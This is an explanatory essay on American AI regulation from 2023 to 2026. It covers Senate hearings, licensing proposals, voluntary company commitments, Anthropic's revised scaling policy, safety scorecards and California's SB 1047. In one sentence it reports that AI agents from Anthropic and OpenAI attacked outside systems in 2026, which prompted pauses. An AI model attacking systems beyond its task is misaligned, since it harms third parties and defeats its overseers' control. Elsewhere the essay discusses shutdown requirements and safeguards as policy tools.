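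Bengio also wanted research on defenses against rogue AI, because some people would ignore any rule. He did not want to leave this work to for-profit companies or a single government. He said a democracy that controlled a superhuman system might stop being a democracy, so several allied countries should run separate laboratories under shared oversight.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shared Bengio's fear of losing control of AI. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, he said "No." He supported an agency and licensing, and wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. He stressed recalls most. If a system helped terrorists build a biological weapon or defamed a real person, the developer would have to withdraw it until the company could show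 that this would not happen again.

Russell argued that no agency could match AI companies' resources, but that the threat of a recall would give a company a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its product. He estimated that AI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. Amodei agreed that government needed a power of recall as well as tests, because some tests would wrongly pass a dangerous model. On misinformation, Russell firmly opposed a "Ministry of Truth." He compared the proper role of government to that of courts, which set standards for finding out what is true without declaring it themselves.

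### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On September 8, 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The outline combined Altman's focus on powerful models with Montgomery's focus on dangerous uses. To hold a license, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment, control data quality and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would work with state attorneys general.

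The outline would also have let injured people sue and made clear that AI companies could not rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It called for export controls, disclosure about training data and models' limitations, labels on AI-generated material, and protections for children. The senators left several hard questions open, including how powerful a model had to be to need a license, how long a licensing decision could take, and what level of risk would justify a refusal.

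At the hearing on September 12, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the framework. He worried about AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, and wanted "safety brakes" that would let people stop it. He favored requiring licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, but not for AI in general. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, so its support suggested that the leading companies could accept the framework, but was weak evidence that smaller ones could.

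William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more skeptical. He called uncontrolled general AI science fiction and said the practical risk lay in particular applications, where people decide how much authority to give a machine. He was open to stricter licensing in high-risk sectors, but argued that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, since others can build models abroad and copy them easily. On this view, strict American rules could move the work abroad without stopping it. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in how AI was regulated, because it sold most of the chips used to train frontier models.

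Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the companies were offering too little. He feared that firms and governments would use AI to exploit and watch people, and described transparency, bias testing and ethics principles as half measures that could make harmful systems look respectable. He wanted enforceable duties of loyalty and care toward the people AI affects, and bans on some practices, including predictive policing. Those bans would limit governments' own use of AI, but he was less concerned about giving regulators too much power.

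### What could go wrong with a licensing agency

Hawley raised the risk of regulatory capture in May, before he and Blumenthal proposed an agency. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, much as Stigler had argued in 1971. Marcus said that with AI, this might produce a regulator that appears active but mainly keeps out small competitors. An exchange between Kennedy and Altman showed one way capture could start. When Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to run a new agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who were qualified.

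As an alternative, Hawley suggested that Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue, arguing that fear of large judgments would make companies take care. Altman thought people could sue already, but he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more, and that existing law barely covered a flood of false stories that harms the public without harming any one person very much. Montgomery supported a duty of care. In July, Blumenthal took up private lawsuits as a check on captured agencies, and the framework ultimately included both an agency and private lawsuits, along with conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff.

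Lawsuits and licenses suit different harms, so using both makes sense. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot can sue. Liability is much weaker against an engineered pandemic, because victims may be unable to trace it to a developer, and the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. A license could prevent that harm, but it is also the remedy that gives officials the most power.

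Licensing and recalls also raised concerns about small firms and open models. The developer of an open model publishes the trained model itself, so others can download, run and alter it. Before the May hearing, Stability AI, which made open image generators, sent the Senate a paper calling open models important for transparency and competition, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*. Open-model projects could struggle to get a license, and a recall hardly works because the developer cannot retrieve copies from other people's computers.

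Bengio saw that as a reason to regulate models before release. Training a large model might cost $100 million, but altering a published one for a harmful purpose could be very cheap. Though he had supported open-source research throughout his career, he urged the government to stop companies from releasing more of the largest models. Amodei thought the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks and that small and medium-sized ones could remain open, but the trend worried him greatly. Their position supports restricting a few future models much more than it supports requiring a license for every open model.

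Booker worried that a handful of companies would dominate AI whether or not Congress licensed them. Altman replied that few companies could afford to train frontier models, and that a small number of developers would be easier to watch. He added that many other businesses could build products on those developers' models. That would spread the use of AI, but those businesses would still depend on the companies that owned the models.

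Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to say exactly which systems a law should cover. Altman said the easiest approach would be a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, which officials would have to revise as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as whether a model could help create novel biological agents, or could persuade people or influence their behavior. The persuasion test would be far too broad without a measure of how much influence counts, since almost any chatbot can change someone's mind about something.

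A capability test also cannot inform a decision to license training, because the model does not exist yet. Regulators could instead use advance estimates of computing to identify the models that need close attention, then test the finished models to decide what safeguards to require. Neither the hearings nor the framework settled on such a two-step rule.

Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, raised the objection about expertise himself. He said Congress could create ten agencies, but the companies "will run circles around them" unless the agencies had scientists as well as money. He said government regulation had five failures for every success. Russell gave the national Do Not Call list as an example of a rule without enforcement, estimating that telemarketers were committing hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year by calling people on it. In reply, Amodei proposed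 funding research on testing, and Marcus proposed bringing in outside scientists. Both would improve an agency's judgment, but building that capacity takes time, and Amodei wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

Altman also warned that regulation could slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress. Graham, who favored a licensing agency, said that international controls would never quite work unless they dealt with China. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month before he testified, thought people slightly overstated the threat. He said China's developers had mostly built copies that were inferior to American systems, though they were very good at surveillance technology. One expert's impression in mid-2023 could justify some confidence in America's lead at the time, but not an assumption that the lead would last.

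### Nine forums behind closed doors

The September hearing came a day before the first AI Insight Forum, as Miller noted in *Transcript* (2023). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, organized nine of these forums by early December with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates together with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer wanted senators to learn quickly from people who disagreed, and argued that people would speak more candidly in private.

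Reporters and the public could not attend the discussions, and at the first forum senators could not question the guests aloud. Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were getting a private chance to influence the Senate. Hawley stayed away and complained that Congress was inviting the largest technology companies to advise it in secret. Schumer said every guest at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. That agreement meant little, since the licenses Altman proposed and the rules for particular uses Montgomery proposed would both give government a role.

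Schumer's office published participants' written statements but not full transcripts, so outsiders can read what a company chose to submit but not how its executive answered critics. In May 2024 the four senators issued a policy roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Congress did not enact the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan.

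### Reports to the government, until January 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden acted without new legislation by signing Executive Order 14110, a long directive on subjects ranging from consumer protection to immigration. Its main requirement for frontier developers was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense.

The order required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They had to report how they protected the training process, who owned and held the trained model, and how they guarded it against theft. They also had to submit the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and describe what they had done to meet safety goals. Until NIST issued guidance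 on red-teaming, the results had to cover any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other dangers.

Under an interim threshold, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The biological threshold was lower because of a fear that a specialized model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The general threshold was ten times as high as the one later adopted in the European Union's AI Act, so it covered very few models and spared nearly all small developers, as Altman had asked.

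The reporting rule was also much weaker than a license, because companies had to report their test results but officials could not use the rule to block a release if the results were bad. This reduced the danger that an official would use approval as leverage, and it still gave the government early warning of risks it might have discovered only after release. Critics still regarded the order as a burden on innovation and objected to using the Defense Production Act to supervise software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it did not complete the rule before Biden left office.

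Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back as president. Three days later he signed another order, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. The companies had sent their reports to the government in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them led officials to prevent a harm, or how much the reporting cost.

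## 2023 to early 2026: what companies promised and what they did

Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not affect the separate promises that companies had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many companies had also written safety frameworks. No American law required a safety framework until 2026, so the record up to then is fair evidence of what companies do when they are bound by little more than their own promises.

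### The White House and Seoul commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the announcement, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration presented them as a first step and promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

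The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

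It was unclear which models the commitments covered. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, which left out everything the companies were selling. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Neither text specified how much testing was enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House also set up no way to monitor the companies.

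The Seoul commitments were more specific. The British and South Korean governments announced them on May 21, 2024, with 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to state the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep the risks below that point. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep them below it, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

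That was a strong promise, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. The text also allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first, with later additions |
| Deadline | Companies were to start at once, with no date for showing results | Framework due by February 2025 |
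| Public evidence | Promised for one commitment of the eight | Promised, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information |
| Penalty for breaking a promise | None | None |

### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. The third major version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24, 2026. It includes rules on chemical and biological weapons.

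The company first defines a capability threshold. In this case, a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Staff then test how close a model comes to the threshold, which has proved harder than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that a novice could build a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials end. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the new policy that it has applied the safeguards in doubtful cases without waiting for proof.

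The safeguards for this threshold are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Trusted users, such as some biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model against theft.

The last step is deciding whether to go ahead. Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the company's public models and its riskier internal ones, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about training or release. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that selects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve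 the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous.

Outsiders have a limited role in checking Anthropic. The company must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up the work of a large, top research team and the public version leaves out important information. None of its models required a review in February 2026, though the company was running trial reviews. Another outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. Like the chemical industry's audits, this check does not cover whether the results were safe.

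The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, but does not need the trust's consent. The policy changes often; Anthropic lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026.

Executives at other companies have similar power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index found no clear sign of a body at Google DeepMind that could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

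### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of whether companies kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if material it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76% of them. The full team of four settled the rest.

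The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Nine companies scored between 37% and 53%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had had the least time.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
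| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting models from theft | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for protection from theft because it scores the software company Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Both averages are low, and at least ten companies published nothing that earned a point. The high score for marking AI content is misleading because companies that made no sound or image models automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

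All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic red-teamed for every type of risk named in the commitment, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the federal government. Wang and colleagues note that companies have a commercial reason to report capabilities. Buyers want to know that a model writes good code but may not ask whether it can help make a pathogen.

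A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required publication and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it secures a model. Wang and colleagues also question whether some promises suited every signatory, since a few companies did little model development and had few models to protect. But they gave credit fairly easily. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

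The study is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about safety. But a company that makes a public promise and publishes nothing about it for more than a year gives the public little reason to rely on that promise.

### The 2026 scorecard and its critics

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of conduct than the White House promises cover. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies by letter in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

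Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The companies did worst on preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, where none got better than a D+. The reviewers found that frameworks often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. xAI had no procedure for linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

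Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One is Stuart Russell, who argued before the Senate in 2023 for licensing and recalls. Such reviewers may know the subject well and still grade more harshly than a panel with mixed views. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each expert choose how to weight the indicators, so readers cannot check how much the choice of experts affected the grades.

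Some of the indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safety. A company does better if it fills in the institute's survey or endorses a statement the institute organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company could reject the ban and still test its models carefully.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open models, whose users decide which safety controls to add. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. Mistral's complaint is reasonable when applied to the grades for companies' internal controls, but it is a weaker defense of the models themselves, since users can also leave safety controls out. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a different project that rated how models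 behave when they act on their own, in which open models also did worst.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' statements about themselves and assumes official reports are truthful. The grades are most useful for showing broad differences, such as the gap between Anthropic and xAI. It is much less certain that OpenAI got worse when its grade fell from a C+ to a C, especially since the institute had added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use.

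### Late reports, missed deadlines and a clause about rivals

Some promises were specific enough for outsiders to check. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

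The Seoul deadline had mixed results. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its former name, Zhipu, still had no published framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute told Mistral to publish a full framework. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months, but didn't do so until August.

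Companies also sometimes published documentation late. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, and published a report on it about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But an experimental model is as useful to a malicious user as a finished one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That was easier to defend, because the White House commitments covered only models that advanced the frontier, but OpenAI itself decided whether GPT-4.1 did.

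In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a company prevents little harm by withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere. This is sometimes true, but a second dangerous model can still add to the risk by reaching more users or being easier to misuse. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If five companies have such a clause and a sixth releases a dangerous model, all five could relax their safeguards without breaking a promise.

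### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that pledge in the February 2026 version.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Total risk depends on all developers, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security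 able to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has an incentive not to admit crossing it.

Anthropic's new policy promises delays in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically. If the company clearly leads, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

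Suppose instead that Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards are both about to finish such a model. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic can proceed if it explains its reasons in a Risk Report. A firm promise would matter most in this situation, because this is when competition puts the most pressure on a company to cut corners.

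But the old promise was less firm than it looked. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points this out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He also concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. The blogger thezvi goes further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

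Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which no other frontier company published in that form, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a pledge to pause would have drawn far more attention than publishing a worrying report.

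They are probably right that honesty is better than an empty promise. But Anthropic had benefited from a reputation for restraint for more than two years, partly because people believed the pledge, and it changed the terms before it had to pause any work because of it. (Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some work later in 2026, after their AI agents had attacked outside systems.) Other companies had weakened their pledges too. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic, and says some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

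Anthropic's main argument, that one company cannot reasonably stop alone, is a reason for a law that binds all of them. Williams and Freund say that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for one. On the other hand, Anthropic wrote its own rules, employed people who believed in them, and still found after two years that some thresholds were ambiguous and some safeguards might be unachievable. If Congress had made the 2023 version law, correcting it would have taken another act of Congress.

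### What companies would have done anyway

The best argument for the promises is that companies did useful and sometimes expensive safety work before any American law required it. The leading developers tested for dangerous capabilities and published many of the results. Anthropic built its classifiers to comply with its own policy and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies added similar classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks to write their own requirements.

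Most of this account comes from Anthropic, though thezvi, one of its critics, agrees that the company implemented the safeguards and influenced other companies. It is harder to know how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 and Anthropic's study of biological risks both came before the White House commitments, and the two companies would probably have continued such work without signing them. They would certainly have described their models' abilities, since doing so helps sell the models.

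Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores cannot establish whether signing changed their behavior. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The association may have helped its members improve, or careful companies may have been more likely to join it.

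The 2026 scorecard allows a rough comparison between companies that made the Seoul promises and companies that didn't. On its scale, where 4.0 is an A, the Seoul signatories Z.ai, xAI and Mistral scored 0.88, 0.65 and 0.33. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which were not among the original signatories, scored 0.87 and 0.47. The top four companies had also signed, but the low scores of the other three signatories show that signing did not ensure that a company was careful. The comparison covers only nine companies in different countries, so it can't show whether signing had a smaller effect.

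Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the measure most likely to have resulted from a promise. Filters that block questions about biology bring in little revenue and can annoy legitimate users, and Anthropic adopted them without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic says its policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which made their importance clear to a growing organization. That is plausible, because a safety team can point to a written rule when other employees want to release on time. But Anthropic wrote the rule because its leaders already worried about biological weapons, and they might have built the filters anyway, perhaps later or less thoroughly. Anthropic also found the burden reasonable. Its experience therefore shows that a company may keep a promise when the burden is moderate, but provides little evidence of what a company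 would do if keeping the promise meant losing its place at the frontier.

Outsiders could better judge the effect of a commitment if companies said what they had changed because of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to identify what it would not have done otherwise. A company could exaggerate in such a report, but its employees would then have a specific public claim to dispute.

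## 2024: California's first safety bill and its veto

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have turned many of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) passed the state Assembly by 48 votes to 16 on August 28 and the state Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. A California law could have reached much of the industry because, as Newsom (2024) noted in his veto message, the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

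### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the two calculation thresholds every year, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that no existing model had reached the $100 million threshold when the Assembly voted.

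The bill dealt only with "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

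Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety protocol similar to the safety frameworks companies already had. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms others could cause by modifying the model or removing its safeguards. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted version and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

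The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, which meant stopping its training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to say when the developer would shut the model down, and the developer had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use internally. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

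The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to comply. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

SB 1047 would not have required companies to get permission to train or release a model, so it stopped well short of the federal licensing that senators had discussed in 2023. It was a form of co-regulation in which companies would write their own protocols, auditors would check them, and the state could sue. thezvi, who supported the bill, summarizes it as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes much of the bill fairly but leaves out the duty of care, under which a company that faithfully followed a weak policy could still break the law.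 A court could consider whether the company's rivals had better policies.

### What the amendments removed

Wiener narrowed the bill in August after companies and others complained of overreach. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had proposed, in a July letter to Assembly Democrat Buffy Wicks, that the bill hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than enforce rules before any harm occurred. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) and MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describe the main changes.

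| Before the August amendments | In the final bill |
|---|---|
| Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk | Developers had to take "reasonable care," a familiar standard in accident law |
| A false statement to the state could lead to criminal charges for perjury | A false statement could lead only to civil penalties |
| A new Frontier Model Division would oversee developers | A nine-member board would approve regulations and guidance, and the attorney general would enforce the law |
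| The state could seek penalties for unsafe practices that had harmed nobody | The largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat |

Wiener also clarified that researchers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's open model would not count as its developers, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

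Even after the amendments, the state could have asked a judge to make a developer write a proper protocol before anyone was hurt. Brookings says the amended bill let the attorney general sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent, but the final text attached a condition of this kind to the penalties based on computing costs, not to court orders.

The change made officials less likely to punish honest mistakes in a young science. It also weakened the bill's deterrent, because a developer that skipped its tests but happened to cause no harm would avoid the largest penalties, and one that caused a $5 billion disaster might be unable to pay for it.

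### Size, misuse, open models and Congress

After the amendments, Anthropic offered cautious support, while OpenAI still said the bill could "stifle innovation," according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Google, Meta and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill but called it a "tough call," Fortune (2024) reported.

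Researchers disagreed as well. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had advised President Biden, opposed the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had testified to the Senate in 2023, supported it. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and former OpenAI employees also backed it. The disagreement crossed party lines. Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, both Democrats in Congress, opposed the bill, while Devon Mathis, a Republican in the Assembly, spoke in favor of it.

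Some critics thought a model's size was a poor measure of its danger. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which promote open AI development, told Wiener that his computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. But a threshold only has to identify which models to test, not which are dangerous, and the agency's yearly revisions would have kept the computing figures up to date.

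The $100 million minimum had a different weakness. It would have protected start-ups, but it would also have exempted models with dangerous capabilities once they became cheap enough to train. If the price of computing had halved, a training run that used to cost $120 million would have cost $60 million, and the law would not have covered the resulting model, even though it was just as capable. The agency could not have corrected this, because only legislators could change the minimum.

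Opponents also argued that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. CalMatters (2024) reports that they expected compliance costs to hurt start-ups and fear of liability to discourage companies from publishing open models. The bill did not make a developer liable merely because a criminal had used its model. Start-ups that trained models for less than $100 million had no duties as developers unless they spent very heavily on fine-tuning a covered model. According to Brookings, developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary accident law, so the bill largely spelled out what that care required. Still, nobody knew exactly what a court would consider reasonable because the field had no agreed safety tests, and the state's guidance was not due until 2027.

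Open models were the hardest case. Their defenders say that openness has helped researchers make AI safer and find problems such as bias. The bill would not have required developers to shut down copies beyond their control, but they would have had to consider what people could do after removing a model's safeguards. A company that has published its model cannot add a filter or close an account when someone misuses it, so it would have needed much stronger evidence of safety before release. A strict court might have prevented publication of the largest models. That would have been a serious loss if the models were harmless, but the bill was meant to stop the release of models that could help someone make a pathogen.

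The last major objection, raised by OpenAI and business groups, was that AI safety is a federal matter. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach to avoid fragmented rules, and cited its members' support for the White House voluntary commitments. Those commitments were national, but nobody monitored or enforced them. Wiener agreed that ideally Congress would handle the issue, but it had not, and his bill would have given way to any federal law that preempted it. Conflicting state laws can be costly for companies, but in 2024 no other state had a law comparable to SB 1047.

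### Newsom's "false sense of security"

Newsom rejected much of the opponents' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might need its own approach if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

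Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous. Biden's 2023 order set a training-compute threshold a thousand times lower than its general one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. But that is a reason to add a lower threshold for such models while keeping the bill's rules for large ones.

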